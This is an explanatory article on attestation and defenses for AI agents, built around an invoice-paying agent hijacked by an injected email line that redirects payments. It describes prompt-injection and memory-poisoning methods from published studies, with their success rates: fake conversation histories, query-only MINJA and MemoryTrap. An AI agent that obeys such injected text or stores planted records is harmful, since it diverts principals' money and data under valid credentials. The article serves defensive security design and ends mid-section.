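# Cognitive-state attestation for AI agents

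## What attestation proves about an AI agent

Cognitive-state attestation is a proposed security check for AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools, a memory and a task. Attestation is signed evidence about a computer system's state that another party checks before trusting the system. Server operators already use it. For example, a database can refuse a connection until it receives evidence that the connecting machine runs approved software. Evidence about software is much less informative for an agent, because the same program with the same model may pay a bill correctly or send the money to a thief, depending on the text it has just read. Cognitive-state attestation would add evidence about that text, what the agent has stored and what it is about to do.

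"Cognitive state" here means the context, memory and plan that determine an agent's next action. It is an engineering label and implies nothing about whether the agent has a mind. The term is not standardized. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler et al.) defines the vocabulary of remote attestation for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, and does not include the term among its roles and artifacts. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of identity systems for agents, uses a similar term, the "configuration and runtime state" of a deployment, but also includes the agent's credentials in it.

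### One cycle of an agent

Each cycle starts when the software around the model assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one step. The context consists of the standing instructions, the history of the task so far, anything retrieved from memory, the descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier tool calls. The software sends this text to the model. The model returns text that may contain a plan, a request to call a tool with particular arguments, or both. The software parses the request, runs the tool under the agent's credentials and adds the result to the history. It may also write something to memory for use in later sessions. The next cycle begins with a longer context.

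The model's weights stay the same from one call to the next, so anything that influences the ninth step has to be in the text the model receives for that step. The model receives that text as one sequence, with the finance department's instructions and a stranger's email side by side. Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it came from the agent's principal, the person or organization the agent acts for. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) traces prompt injection to this shared sequence, because a language model has no inherent way to tell a trusted instruction from hostile content inside the data.

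Take an agent that pays supplier invoices for a company. Suppliers send their invoices by email. The agent opens each one, finds the supplier's record in its memory, checks the amount against the purchase order and instructs a payments service to transfer the money. One supplier is a paper merchant, whose record holds an account number ending in 4410. When the agent has the merchant's March invoice open, its cognitive state consists of:

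- the standing instructions from the finance department;
- the descriptions of its tools, which let it read the mailbox, search purchase orders, read and write supplier records, and make payments;
- the history of the steps it has taken on this invoice;
- the merchant's record as retrieved from memory, and the other suppliers' records that remain in storage;
- the text of the invoice and of the email that carried it;
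- the plan, which is to pay the invoiced amount to the account ending in 4410.

This list includes none of the things that existing attestation covers, which are the model's weights, the credential for the payments service and the container image that holds the agent's program.

### How remote attestation works

Birkholz and colleagues divide attestation among several roles. The attester is the system under examination. One part of it, the attesting environment, measures another part, the target environment, and signs the measurements as evidence. A measurement is typically a cryptographic hash of code, configuration or data, which is a short value that changes completely if a single character of the input changes. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, which are known to be good and usually come from whoever made the hardware or software. It then signs an attestation result.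 The relying party, the service with something to protect, reads that result, applies its own policy and grants or refuses the request.

For the invoice agent, the attester is the server that runs the agent, the company's security team operates the verifier, and the payments service is the relying party. The reference values come from the company's own build system. Birkholz and colleagues open with a very similar case, a bank's backend that refuses to transact with any system not known to be in a good state. Because the verifier is separate from the relying party, the payments service needs to trust only one signer and can leave the details of every processor and operating system to the verifier.

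Evidence about a program is only as good as the evidence about everything beneath it, so attestation usually proceeds in layers, with each layer measuring the next before starting it. In the RFC's example, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating system kernel, which could then measure an application. For an agent, the chain therefore ends at launch. Matching hashes show that the expected program was loaded, but the measurements are made before the agent receives any input, such as an invoice.

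An attacker could also replay a good report from last week. To prevent this, the verifier can send a nonce, an unpredictable number that the attester signs together with its measurements. A correct reply proves that the attester signed after the verifier sent the number, but not when the measured values arose. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that the system's state may also change immediately after it produces the evidence, and they aim to keep the gap short enough for the relying party to accept. A few minutes may be acceptable for a kernel that stays the same until the next update, but an agent's context changes at every step. In the RFC's passport model, the attester keeps its result and presents it to one service after another, so the agent could have read forty emails since the verifier last checked its evidence.

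A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware to strengthen the evidence. It is an isolated area of a processor, as in Intel's SGX and TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, designed to prevent the host from reading or changing its code and data. It can also attest what it runs, so a remote party can check that it is running a particular, unmodified program. If the company runs the invoice agent in a TEE at a cloud provider, a dishonest administrator there cannot simply edit the agent's working memory. But the TEE runs any program its owner loads, on any input that program accepts, which for the invoice agent includes email.

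### How SPIRE issues an identity

Workload identity, which is common in cloud systems, is lighter than hardware attestation. The infrastructure checks a running process's host, container or service account, then issues the process a short-lived credential. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone, is an open standard for these credentials, and SPIRE is its reference implementation. Otsuka and colleagues rated ten standards, regulations and guidelines for use with agents. They marked only SPIFFE, grouped with a related IETF effort, as ready for production, and noted that it provides identity but not authorization.

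An administrator first writes a registration entry on the SPIRE server. The entry names an identity and lists the properties, or selectors, that a process must have to receive it. For the invoice agent, it might require the namespace "finance", the service account "invoice-agent" and a specific image digest. A namespace is a partition of the cluster in Kubernetes, the system that schedules the company's containers, and a service account is the name under which a container runs. The digest is a hash that identifies the packaged program.

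SPIRE then checks the machine, which Kubernetes calls a node. Each node runs a small daemon. (The documentation calls it an "agent", but it is a conventional program with no language model.) SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the procedure on an Amazon server. The daemon obtains an identity document for the machine and passes it to the SPIRE server, which validates the document through Amazon's interface and issues the daemon an identity. The daemon then collects the registration entries for its node and keeps the corresponding credentials ready.

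The last check, workload attestation, is on the process itself. SPIFFE summarizes it as answering the question "Who is this process?" When the invoice agent's program requests a credential through a local socket, the daemon gets the caller's process ID from the kernel. A plug-in uses the ID to find the container and queries the kubelet, the Kubernetes service on that node, for the container's details. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the details returned for one test container, which included its namespace, service account, node, labels, and image with its SHA-256 digest. If a container's details include every selector in the registration entry, the daemon returns a signed credential, called an SVID, and its private key. The payments service can then check the signature to identify which registered workload is calling.

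How much an identity proves about a workload depends on the registration entry. The sample entry in SPIFFE's Kubernetes guide lists a namespace and a service account but no image, so any program running in that namespace under that account would receive the identity. SPIFFE's *Configuring SPIRE* allows several kinds of selector on one workload, and a designer who wants the credential to be evidence of what code is running should include the image's digest as a selector. The digest is safer than the image's tag, a human-readable label such as a version name, because somebody can push a different image under the same tag, as SPIRL's *Docker Workload Attestor*, a vendor's manual for a comparable product, warns.

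The procedure also depends on the machine being uncompromised. Unit 42 showed that an attacker with root access to a node can obtain the identities of other workloads on it. The group had not seen this attack in the wild, but it advises treating every identity on a compromised node as compromised. A relying party would see nothing unusual, because the credentials are real.

### The same agent after an injected note

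Suppose the merchant's March invoice includes an extra line, added by someone who had broken into the merchant's mailbox. The line says that the merchant has changed banks and that the recipient should update the supplier record and pay into an account ending in 9027. The agent's software puts the email into the model's context, as it does with every email. The model may well ignore the line. If the model follows it, it makes two ordinary tool calls, one to write the new account to memory and one to make the payment, and the payments service receives a well-formed request over an authenticated connection.

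| What a service can examine | Before the note | After the note |
|---|---|---|
| Container image digest | matches | matches |
| Hash of the model's weights | matches | matches |
| Namespace and service account | match | match |
| SVID | valid | valid |
| TEE evidence | valid | valid |
| Payee in the agent's plan | account ending in 4410 | account ending in 9027 |

None of the checks malfunctioned. The evidence correctly identifies the program as the approved one and the process as the registered one, but it doesn't include the payee because nobody measured it. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (2020) describes SPIFFE's verification as covering the infrastructure under a workload and how the workload was provisioned onto it, both of which concern how the process came to be running.

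The change to the supplier record stays in the agent's memory, so when the merchant sends a clean invoice in April, the agent retrieves the changed record and the money goes to 9027 again. A reviewer who read all of April's incoming mail would find no injected instruction.

Li and colleagues call an agent in this condition a hijacked authorized agent. They write about supercomputing centers, where an agent inherits a scientist's login and file permissions, but the same reasoning applies to accounts payable. Authentication stops a rogue agent that has no credentials, and authorization limits what a hostile agent may do with the credentials it has. A hijacked agent doesn't need to break in or raise its privileges, because it already holds a legitimate user's credentials and uses them to carry out somebody else's instructions. They write that the defender's tools check "identity, but not intent".

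Otsuka and colleagues make the point more generally in an April 2026 report. They argue that current mechanisms authenticate the container of identity (a token, a certificate or an SVID) but don't examine its content, meaning the model weights, the system prompt and the intent behind the next tool call. This is partly overstated, because a hash can cover weights and a fixed system prompt, and they describe a proposal that puts a hash of the model's parameters into an identity document. Their argument is strongest for intent, where they distinguish two gaps.

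The term "semantic intent gap" refers to the category error of assuming that a cryptographically correct result is also correct in meaning. For example, an agent compromised by prompt injection may copy sensitive data out of a database. The TEE confirms that the loaded code is running. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without disclosing the data behind it, confirms that the agent was authorized to read the database. Both proofs are sound even though the agent has leaked the data.

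The agent identity integrity gap concerns control of a particular agent. A credential shows which model is running and that a trusted operator issued it. It cannot show that the agent is still carrying out its registered principal's wishes, or that only one copy of the agent is using the credential. Injection, the weakness that matters for the invoice agent, can give an attacker control of a verified agent mid-session while its token stays valid. The identity system cannot detect the change of control or withdraw trust in response. Otsuka and colleagues include two other weaknesses in this gap: many clones can present one credential, and one agent can impersonate another in a chain of delegated tasks.

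The paper describes these gaps as boundary conditions that engineering alone will not remove. Its discussion leaves open whether anyone could ever prove intent cryptographically, but its conclusion states flatly that nobody can. The paper is a review of about 80 sources, which can support a finding that no existing mechanism proves intent, but not that proving it is impossible. In place of a credential that is either valid or revoked, the paper proposes a confidence score that rises and falls with how closely an agent's observed behavior matches what it declares. It presents the score as a frame for research and gives no method of calculating it.

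The payments service may not need proof of intent. It could check only whether the account number came from a source that the company allows to change supplier records. That check would have stopped the payment to 9027 without requiring a theory of what the model was trying to do.

### Why a context has no reference value

The RFC's architecture allows evidence about an agent's context. Birkholz and colleagues leave the content of claims open and say that evidence may include configuration data, telemetry and even inferences. An engineer could have the agent's software hash the full context before every model call and sign the hash inside a TEE. The verifier would receive authentic, fresh evidence but would have no reference value to compare it with.

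Code is easy to compare because it has few approved versions. If the company releases a new build of the invoice agent every two weeks, the verifier holds one good digest, or two while an update is rolling out, and has reason to refuse any other value. But if the agent handles 200 invoices a day in five steps each, there are a thousand contexts a day, and practically all of them are new because each holds a different invoice, history or date. No one can supply the reference values in advance, because no one knows what next month's invoices will contain. Collecting them afterwards does not help either, because a hash can only be used to check whether two texts are identical. The verifier would find an unknown value both for a context with the forged bank details and for one with a corrected postal address.

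Some parts of a context change more often than others. The standing instructions and tool descriptions change only when somebody edits them, so a hash works as well for them as it does for code. Supplier records change rarely and for legitimate reasons, so a fixed hash will eventually reject a correct record. For these, a verifier needs evidence that each change came through an authorized route. The invoice text and the history are new each time, so comparing them with a known value is useless.

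Birkholz and colleagues also provide for comparisons other than equality. A verifier may check that a value lies within a range, belongs to a set or matches another claim in the same evidence. "The payee is in the set of accounts that the finance department has confirmed" is a reference value in their sense, although it does not cover the rest of the context. Such a check requires someone to decide beforehand which property matters and to keep the list of confirmed accounts somewhere the agent cannot write to.

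Even if a verifier could somehow approve an agent's context, that would not determine the agent's next action. Otsuka and colleagues point out that identical inputs can produce different outputs, because these systems commonly pick each word with some randomness. Evidence about the context describes the inputs to a decision, so a relying party that wants to know the output has to look at the tool call.

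### Earlier attempts to attest behavior

*Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) called existing hash-based attestation "static, inexpressive" and a poor fit for networks of different machines and open systems. A hash identifies a program's file but does not show whether the program follows a protocol, and two programs that behave the same way on different platforms have different hashes. The paper proposed using a language-based virtual machine, a trusted layer of software that executes a program's portable code and can therefore observe what the code does. The virtual machine would attest properties of the running program, and the same properties would hold on any platform. Haldar and colleagues built a prototype with two applications, a peer-to-peer network protocol and a distributed computing task.

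Unlike a hash taken at boot, this provided evidence about what a program does, and it could follow the program while it ran. In *Semantic Remote Attestation*, a short commentary on the work, Bechtold (2005) argued that the real purpose of remote attestation had always been to establish how a program behaves, because a remote party wants to know whether the program is malicious, not which program it is.

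The software that runs an agent's loop is in a similar position to that virtual machine. It assembles every context and executes every tool call, so it can report on both. But program code has defined semantics, so a virtual machine can determine that an instruction opens a network connection or writes outside a permitted area. The sentence "We have changed banks" has no such definition. It could be a routine notice from the merchant or a thief's attempt at fraud, and the software that passes it to the model cannot determine which from the words alone. Runtime attestation had a similar problem with conventional software, because nobody had settled what counts as trustworthy behavior for an operating system or an application.

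Li and colleagues have revived the idea for agents as "behavioral attestation". Their system compares an agent's actions with constraints derived from its task: which files it may read, which network addresses it may contact, which tools it may call and how much data it may send. They describe the concept as fundamentally new, which is hard to accept given the 2004 paper, though the application to hijacked language-model agents is a real difference. Such constraints also avoid the shortage of reference values, because the verifier can check actions against rules written in advance instead of needing a list of good contexts. For the invoice agent, these rules have to be quite specific. A rule that lets the agent call the payment tool allows the transfer to 9027 as well as the one to 4410, unless it also specifies which accounts belong to suppliers.

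## Deciding which manipulation to guard against

A rule that pays only confirmed supplier accounts is worth little if the attacker can add an account to the list. The first task in designing a check is therefore to write down, for each part of the agent's state, who should be able to change it, who else could, and by what route. For the invoice agent, the result might look like this:

| Part of the state | Who should change it | Who else could, and how |
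|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | the finance department, through a reviewed release | anyone with write access to the server |
| Tool descriptions | whoever runs the tool, before the company approves it | the same provider after approval, or an intruder on its server |
| Supplier records in memory | the agent, on evidence that the finance department accepts | an intruder in the database, someone who restores a backup, or anyone whose email persuades the agent |
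| History of the task | the software around the model | anyone whose text comes back from a tool |
| Invoice and covering email | the supplier | anyone who can send email to the invoice address |
| Plan | the model | anyone who can change one of the other parts |

The supplier records need the most care because a thief with the database password can edit a record directly, and one with only an email account can try to get the agent to make the same edit.

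Some routes into memory are easy to miss. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four. A text can contain an explicit instruction to remember something. The system prompt can contain a standing instruction to save useful information, which leaves the model to judge what is useful. The software can summarize a long history when the context fills up or the session ends, and keep the summary. Some agents also save a procedure from a completed task to reuse on similar ones. If the designer of the invoice agent lists only the tool that writes supplier records, the inventory will miss a bank account that enters memory as part of a summary.

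The text can come from almost anything the agent reads. Forcepoint, a security company, lists compromised web pages, shared documents, support tickets, email footers, chat messages and PDFs with hidden text, according to ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?*

### Out-of-band tampering and in-band manipulation

Out-of-band tampering changes an agent's stored state or tool descriptions outside its normal workflow, as the thief with the database password does. In-band manipulation steers the agent through inputs that arrive in its normal workflow, like the forged line in the March invoice. Only out-of-band tampering is defined precisely enough for a machine to test for it.

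*ELEPHANTAGENT* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for protecting an agent's memory and tool descriptions, defines manipulation by comparing the real agent with an ideal copy that nobody can interfere with. Both start from the same approved state, C₀. The ideal copy handles the same requests, with the same model outputs and tool results, passing through states C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on. After completing t requests, the real agent may continue only if its state hashes to hₜ, the hash of Cₜ. Any other value means that the state contains a change from outside the workflow or is an old version. A user can still edit a file by hand by approving the exact old and new contents, and the edit then becomes part of the sequence.

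This avoids the shortage of reference values for contexts because nobody has to predict a good state. The reference value is the hash of the last state the agent reached through authorized steps.

But the ideal copy receives the same tool results as the real agent, including hostile ones. If a forged invoice leads both to write 9027 into the merchant's record, their hashes match, and the changed record is by definition the correct next state. Jin and colleagues saw this in their own prototype when they appended a malicious notice to an otherwise ordinary software advisory. In all ten trials, the notice entered the agent's state through steps that the prototype recorded as authorized.

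They also had the host machine rewrite a cached copy of the advisory. The check passed again in all ten trials, because the file was outside the protected state and the agent read it as an ordinary tool result. Which attacks count as out-of-band therefore depends on what the designer chooses to protect. For example, if an intruder changes the company's purchase-order database, the false order reaches the invoice agent in-band unless the protected state includes that database.

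No comparable test exists for in-band manipulation, because an invoice agent has to act on what it reads in invoices. Whether the agent has been manipulated depends on what its principal intended, and one cannot tell from the words "We have changed banks" whether the finance department would want the agent to act on them.

Researchers can avoid this problem in experiments because they write the attacks themselves. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent's memory ends up containing the attacker's intended instruction or a paraphrase of it. They give that instruction to a language model, which compares it with the memory. A payments service can't make this comparison because it doesn't have the attacker's intended instruction.

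Researchers use the term "memory poisoning" both for direct edits to a database and for false facts that an agent saves by itself. Jin and colleagues note that the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of threats from a software-security foundation, includes memory poisoning as a category. A buyer whose vendor promises protection from memory poisoning should find out which of these two manipulations the product covers.

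### Four properties a check might establish

A check on an agent's state can aim to establish any of these properties:

- Integrity: only authorized steps and approved edits have changed the state.
- Freshness: there is no later authorized version that the agent should be using instead.
- Known provenance: a record shows where each item came from and what has changed it since.
- Faithfulness to the principal's intent: acting on the state would do what the principal wants.

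Jin and colleagues prove that their protocol provides integrity and freshness, given assumptions about hardware and cryptography. They describe a state that passes the protocol's checks as "faithfully evolved", a term that refers to how the state came about and not to whether it matches anyone's intent.

One property can hold while another fails. Suppose the merchant used an account ending in 2208 until last year. If somebody restores an old backup, the agent gets a genuine but outdated record, so integrity holds and freshness fails. The March email has accurate provenance because the merchant's mailbox sent it, but a thief wrote the instruction. A clerk who corrects a mistyped account number directly in the database breaks integrity, even though the finance department wants the correction.

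| Route | Integrity | Freshness | Provenance record | Principal's intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder edits a supplier record in the database | fails | holds | has no source for the change | fails |
| Intruder restores an old copy of memory | holds | fails | accurate for the old copy | usually fails |
| Tool provider changes a description after approval | fails | holds | names the provider | may fail |
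| Stranger's email leads the agent to change a record | holds | holds | shows an outside sender | fails |
| Email from the merchant's hijacked mailbox does the same | holds | holds | names the merchant | fails |
| Another user plants a false record in a shared memory | holds | holds | shows the other user | fails |
| Document contains a forged record of past reasoning | holds | holds | shows the document | fails |
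| False claim enters memory as part of a summary | holds | holds | lost, unless the summary keeps its sources | fails |
| Clerk corrects a typing error without approval | fails | holds | has no source for the change | holds |

Every in-band route in the table leaves integrity and freshness intact. Provenance can help with some of these routes, but only if the software records it and the attacker writes from a source the company does not already trust.

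### How often attacks on memory succeed

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, attacked memory by both routes. Their main target was ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. They began with plain prompt injection. A reply on X asked the agent to transfer 0.001 ether, and the agent did so on a test network. After a similar request, it transferred real money on the main Ethereum network. Marking outside text as data, and telling the model not to follow instructions in it, stopped this attack.

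The researchers then attacked the agent's memory, which all its users and platforms shared. They sent a message on Discord that contained a fake conversation history and ended with a harmless question. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When a user later asked on X for a transfer, the agent sent test-network funds to the attacker's address. In a separate experiment, they wrote a similar instruction directly into an agent's database, and a transfer again went to the attacker. Both methods put a wrong payee in memory, but an integrity check would catch only the database edit.

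Patlan and colleagues also built a benchmark and ran it on four models from 2024 and early 2025. The success rate of injection through tool results fell almost to zero on Claude Sonnet 3.7, but injection through memory still succeeded in 55.1 percent of cases on the most advanced model tested. Because the benchmark places the false memory in the prompt, this figure measures how often a model acts on such a memory, not how hard it is to plant one.

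Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) also measured planting in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. Their attack, MINJA, requires a memory that several users share, but no access beyond an ordinary user's. The attacker asks questions that include a false claim, for example that one patient's data is now under another patient's number. The agent saves its answers as examples for later use. The attacker repeats this with less and less of the claim in the question, until the stored record looks like any other. The researchers tested agents for shopping, health records and multiple-choice questions, running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. On average, 98.2 percent of attempts to inject a malicious record succeeded, and 76.8 percent of later questions about the victim produced the reasoning the attacker wanted.

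In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argued that these conditions were idealized and repeated the attack on a health-records agent. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62 percent of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53 percent on Llama 3.1 8B. With six legitimate records already in memory, two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to 6.67 percent and zero. The Llama agent still accepted nearly all the malicious records but followed the correct examples. When the agents retrieved ten records for each question instead of three, success rose to 38 and 27 percent.

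This was a small test, with one pair of patients, one target question and a retrieval method that compares spelling rather than meaning. In the original study, Dong and colleagues had also mixed harmless queries with their attack queries, although none of the harmless ones concerned the victim. They found that more harmless records could weaken the attack. On one health database, its success rate fell from 68.9 to 31.1 percent as the number of harmless queries rose from 25 to 100, but it stayed above 80 percent on another database and in the shopping task.

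When the attack weakened, it was probably because correct records competed with the malicious ones at retrieval. The invoice agent would get little of this protection. It keeps only one record per supplier, so a false account number replaces the correct one.

Both teams also asked a language model to recognize the attacks, with poor results. Dong and colleagues wrote a detection prompt for the health-records agents that caught 131 of 135 attacks on one database but none of 135 on the shopping agent. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues used a model to help score the trustworthiness of each candidate memory. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 at the maximum score, 54 of them malicious. Such scores measure how plausible a memory looks to the model, and an attacker can try to make a malicious memory look plausible.

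### Results from 2026

Experiments with newer models still find that attacks often succeed. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested five memory designs on four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agent is an office assistant whose memory already holds a week of ordinary work. The attacker cannot use the agent and can only send it emails or calendar invitations. Across 16 scenarios, the assistants stored the attacker's false content about 98 percent of the time. Once they had retrieved it, they acted on it about 60 percent of the time on average.

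This is a closer match for accounts payable than a replication of MINJA, whose attacker queries the agent directly. In one example, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address and later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker. The invoice fraud works the same way, with a bank account in place of the email address.

The design of the memory also makes a large difference. Dash and colleagues ran two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. Malicious content reached memory in 34 percent of cases on OpenClaw and 67 percent on HERMES, which saves information more readily and loads its memory into every new session. Malicious content both reached memory and affected later behavior in about 5 percent of attempts on OpenClaw and 43 percent on HERMES, calculated by multiplying the rates for the two steps for each type of attack and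 averaging the results.

The two agents differed most on false facts that contain no instruction, such as "The merchant's account ends in 9027." OpenClaw stored 8 percent of them and HERMES 64.5 percent. Detectors built for prompt injection are also weak here. The four that Dash and colleagues tested flagged only 11 to 43 percent of attacks that resemble legitimate content. The benchmark delivered emails and web pages as labeled blocks of untrusted text instead of through real tool calls, so rates in a working deployment may differ. Neither this team nor Torres and colleagues tested the largest current models.

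*MemPoison* (2026), a test of ten agents, found that content from tools and other agents corrupted memory more often than users' input did. For the invoice agent, the mailbox is therefore a bigger concern than the finance staff who give it tasks.

Researchers have also found the weakness in a commercial product, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, the Cisco researcher Idan Habler describes MemoryTrap, a method of compromising the agent's memory. A single poisoned entry could spread across sessions, users and subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). Cisco has disclosed the method, and a fix is in place. The interview gives no success rates, so it is evidence that the attack was possible but not of how reliably it worked.

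Habler also warns of "trust laundering", in which untrusted data mixes with trusted data and is later treated as trusted. The invoice agent would do this if it copied an account number from a stranger's email into a supplier record without noting the source. A later check would find the number in the company's own records, with nothing to show that it came from the email.

### The choice for the invoice agent

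Published defenses start from different assumptions about the attacker. Torres and colleagues assume that nobody can tamper with the memory store from outside, and propose screening what the agent saves and retrieves. Jin and colleagues protect the store from outside tampering but can deal with in-band content only afterwards, by restoring an earlier state. A company that adopts one of these designs also adopts its assumptions and should write them down.

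For the invoice agent, the company should first guard against in-band changes to bank details. The attacker needs only an email account, and one false record diverts every later payment to that supplier. There is no general test of intent, but the company can set a strict rule for this field. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that Forcepoint has proposed scoring the risk of each memory and giving extra weight to payment instructions and banking details, whatever their source. A company could go further and block any emailed change to an account number until a member of staff has confirmed it with the supplier by telephone.

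Restored backups and direct edits to the database come second. Fewer people can make these changes, but integrity and freshness have exact definitions, so a check can give a yes-or-no answer without interpreting any text.

The designer should also record the attacks that the check will not stop. For example, the merchant's own bookkeeper might supply a fraudulent account number and confirm it when the finance department calls. The agent's state would then have integrity, freshness and accurate provenance, but the agent would still pay the fraudulent account, as the finance department instructed.

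## Measuring the platform, model, prompt and tools

If the company blocks emailed changes to account numbers, a program must enforce the block, and an intruder who can replace that program can remove the block. The company therefore needs evidence about the agent's fixed parts before it can rely on any check of the changing parts, and hashes can provide that evidence.

Existing practice often measures nothing beyond the container image. But the agent's behavior also depends on other components that stay fixed during a run: the model's weights, the system prompt, the tools' code, the policy that limits tool calls, and any adapter (a small file of extra weights that adjusts a model for a particular job).

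### What to hash and who supplies the reference value

Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, describe how to measure most of these parts. Theirs is the core document of MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, a set of drafts that MITRE, which runs research centers for the US government, wrote with two security companies. For the invoice agent, a similar list might look like this:

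| Part | Who supplies the reference value | What a mismatch means |
|---|---|---|
| Processor firmware | the processor's maker and the cloud provider | the machine runs outdated or altered firmware |
| Kernel of the virtual machine | whoever builds the virtual machine | someone changed the system beneath the agent |
| Agent's code and libraries | the company's build system | the program is not the released build |
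| Model weights | the model's publisher | the model is a different or altered one |
| Adapter | the team that trained it | someone replaced or retrained the adapter |
| System prompt | the finance department, through a reviewed release | someone edited the standing instructions |
| Tool code | the company's build system or the tool's provider | a tool may act differently under the same name |
| Policy | the security team | the limits on the agent's actions have changed |

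After a mismatch, an engineer has to compare the files to learn whether somebody inserted an instruction or corrected a spelling mistake. A match shows that the part is the approved one, but not that approving it was wise. If the approved system prompt tells the agent to save any useful information it reads, the hash will match on every run, even when the agent saves text from strangers' emails to its memory.

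For firmware, the verifier usually requires a minimum version instead of one exact value, so that nobody can roll back to a version with a known vulnerability. For the kernel and the monitoring programs, Spina and colleagues require reference values from the platform's vendor that the customer can't override. This is meant to stop an insider with permission to deploy software from approving a tampered kernel. The same separation would suit the invoice agent's policy, so that the developers who deploy the agent can't approve new payment rules on their own.

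Model weight files can exceed 100 gigabytes, so hashing them at every start takes too long. Spina and colleagues instead propose authenticated encryption, in which decryption fails if anyone has altered the encrypted file. They consider this equivalent to a hash, but it is slightly weaker on its own, because successful decryption proves only that someone with the key encrypted the file. An older model encrypted under the same key would also decrypt. They also recommend recording a digest of the file, which solves this problem if the verifier compares the digest with a reference value.

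If the company calls a model hosted by a provider, it cannot hash the weights. It can check the model's name in its own configuration, but the provider could serve a different model under that name. Proving which model produced an output is a separate problem.

The system prompt is easy to hash, but it should have its own file, as Spina and colleagues recommend, because a prompt embedded in the source code is covered only by the hash of the whole image. If software inserts today's date or a supplier's name into the prompt, the hash changes whenever those values do, so the designer should keep the fixed text separate from the inserted text. The measurement has to cover the fixed text that actually goes to the model, because a tampered program could hash the approved file and send a different one.

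The digest of the container image covers any tool that runs inside the container. When a tool runs on another company's server, the invoice company can hash only the tool description it received, unless the tool's provider attests the server. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can log a hash of each program as it loads. However, many agents are Python programs, and Spina and colleagues warn that IMA may miss code that a Python or Node.js program fetches or generates while running.

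### Binding the measurements to one run

The payments service must verify that the hashes describe the machine it is talking to and the request it is about to grant. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that links the hashes to both. Omega runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine, a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine. The model runs on an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor (GPU) with similar protection.

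Omega's design divides the virtual machine into privilege levels that AMD's hardware enforces. A small program called the trusted monitor has the highest level. The platform software sits below it, together with an orchestrator that starts the agents and intercepts their tool calls. The agents and the model have the lowest level, so they cannot alter the programs that measure them. The evidence builds up as follows:

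1. The processor measures the trusted monitor before the virtual machine starts and includes the hash in its signed report.
2. The monitor loads the virtual machine's firmware, which loads the platform software. The monitor records a hash of each and lets the boot continue only if both match the reference values stored inside it.
3. The platform checks the GPU's own signed evidence, which includes its identity, its firmware version and its confidential-computing capabilities. It then opens an encrypted channel to the GPU.
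4. The user sends a nonce. The platform creates a key pair and obtains a processor report that includes the nonce, a hash of the GPU's evidence and a hash of the public key. If everything checks out, the user and the platform agree on a key for encrypting later requests.
5. The first time an application runs, the platform fetches its code, model, adapters and policy, hashes each one and keeps the hashes in protected memory.
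6. After each run, the platform hashes the user's input, the user's policy and the result. It combines these with the stored hashes and a new nonce.

Bodea and colleagues call the final report differential because the platform measures only what is new and reuses the rest. The public key in step 4 prevents a relay attack, in which a compromised server obtains a genuine report from a healthy machine and presents it as its own. The public key ensures that the user shares a key with the machine the report describes.

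The team modeled the protocol in Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols. They proved that if a user accepts the final report, a genuine Omega instance computed the reported result for that request. The proof assumes that processor and GPU attestation work correctly.

Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Attesting the input and output added about 0.2 seconds. The first run takes about 25 seconds, but the system can reuse most of that work. At 0.2 seconds each, 200 invoices a day would add 40 seconds of processing.

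In the paper's speed comparisons, which exclude the time spent on measurement, Omega was on average 7 percent slower than ordinary virtual machines and 36 percent slower than containers. It was 5 to 20 percent faster per turn than a setup that gave each agent its own confidential virtual machine.

The prototype lacks the design's isolation between privilege levels, and the team evaluated it without the trusted boot. They estimated that switching between levels would add at most 0.03 percent to running time, which is probably a fair guide to the slowdown but doesn't test whether the isolation holds. Bodea and colleagues also assume that a component behaves as measured once Omega has validated it, and they do not try to defend against its later compromise.

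The policy hash is the most useful hash in the report for the invoice agent. Omega's orchestrator checks each tool call outside the model, and its rules can restrict arguments. A rule could therefore limit payments to the finance department's list of confirmed accounts. A report with that rule's hash gives the payments service evidence that the rule was in force, which helps even when an email contains a forged line.

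Bodea and colleagues tested policies against five kinds of attack in which hostile text had already reached the model's context. The attacks succeeded 90 to 100 percent of the time without the policies and never with them. The team wrote a policy for each attack, so the test shows that enforcement works when the policy writer has anticipated the attack. In one case, the hostile text told the agent to add 1,000 to any transfer. The policy required the user to confirm the payment, so it would stop the attack only if the user noticed the wrong amount.

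### Who produces the evidence

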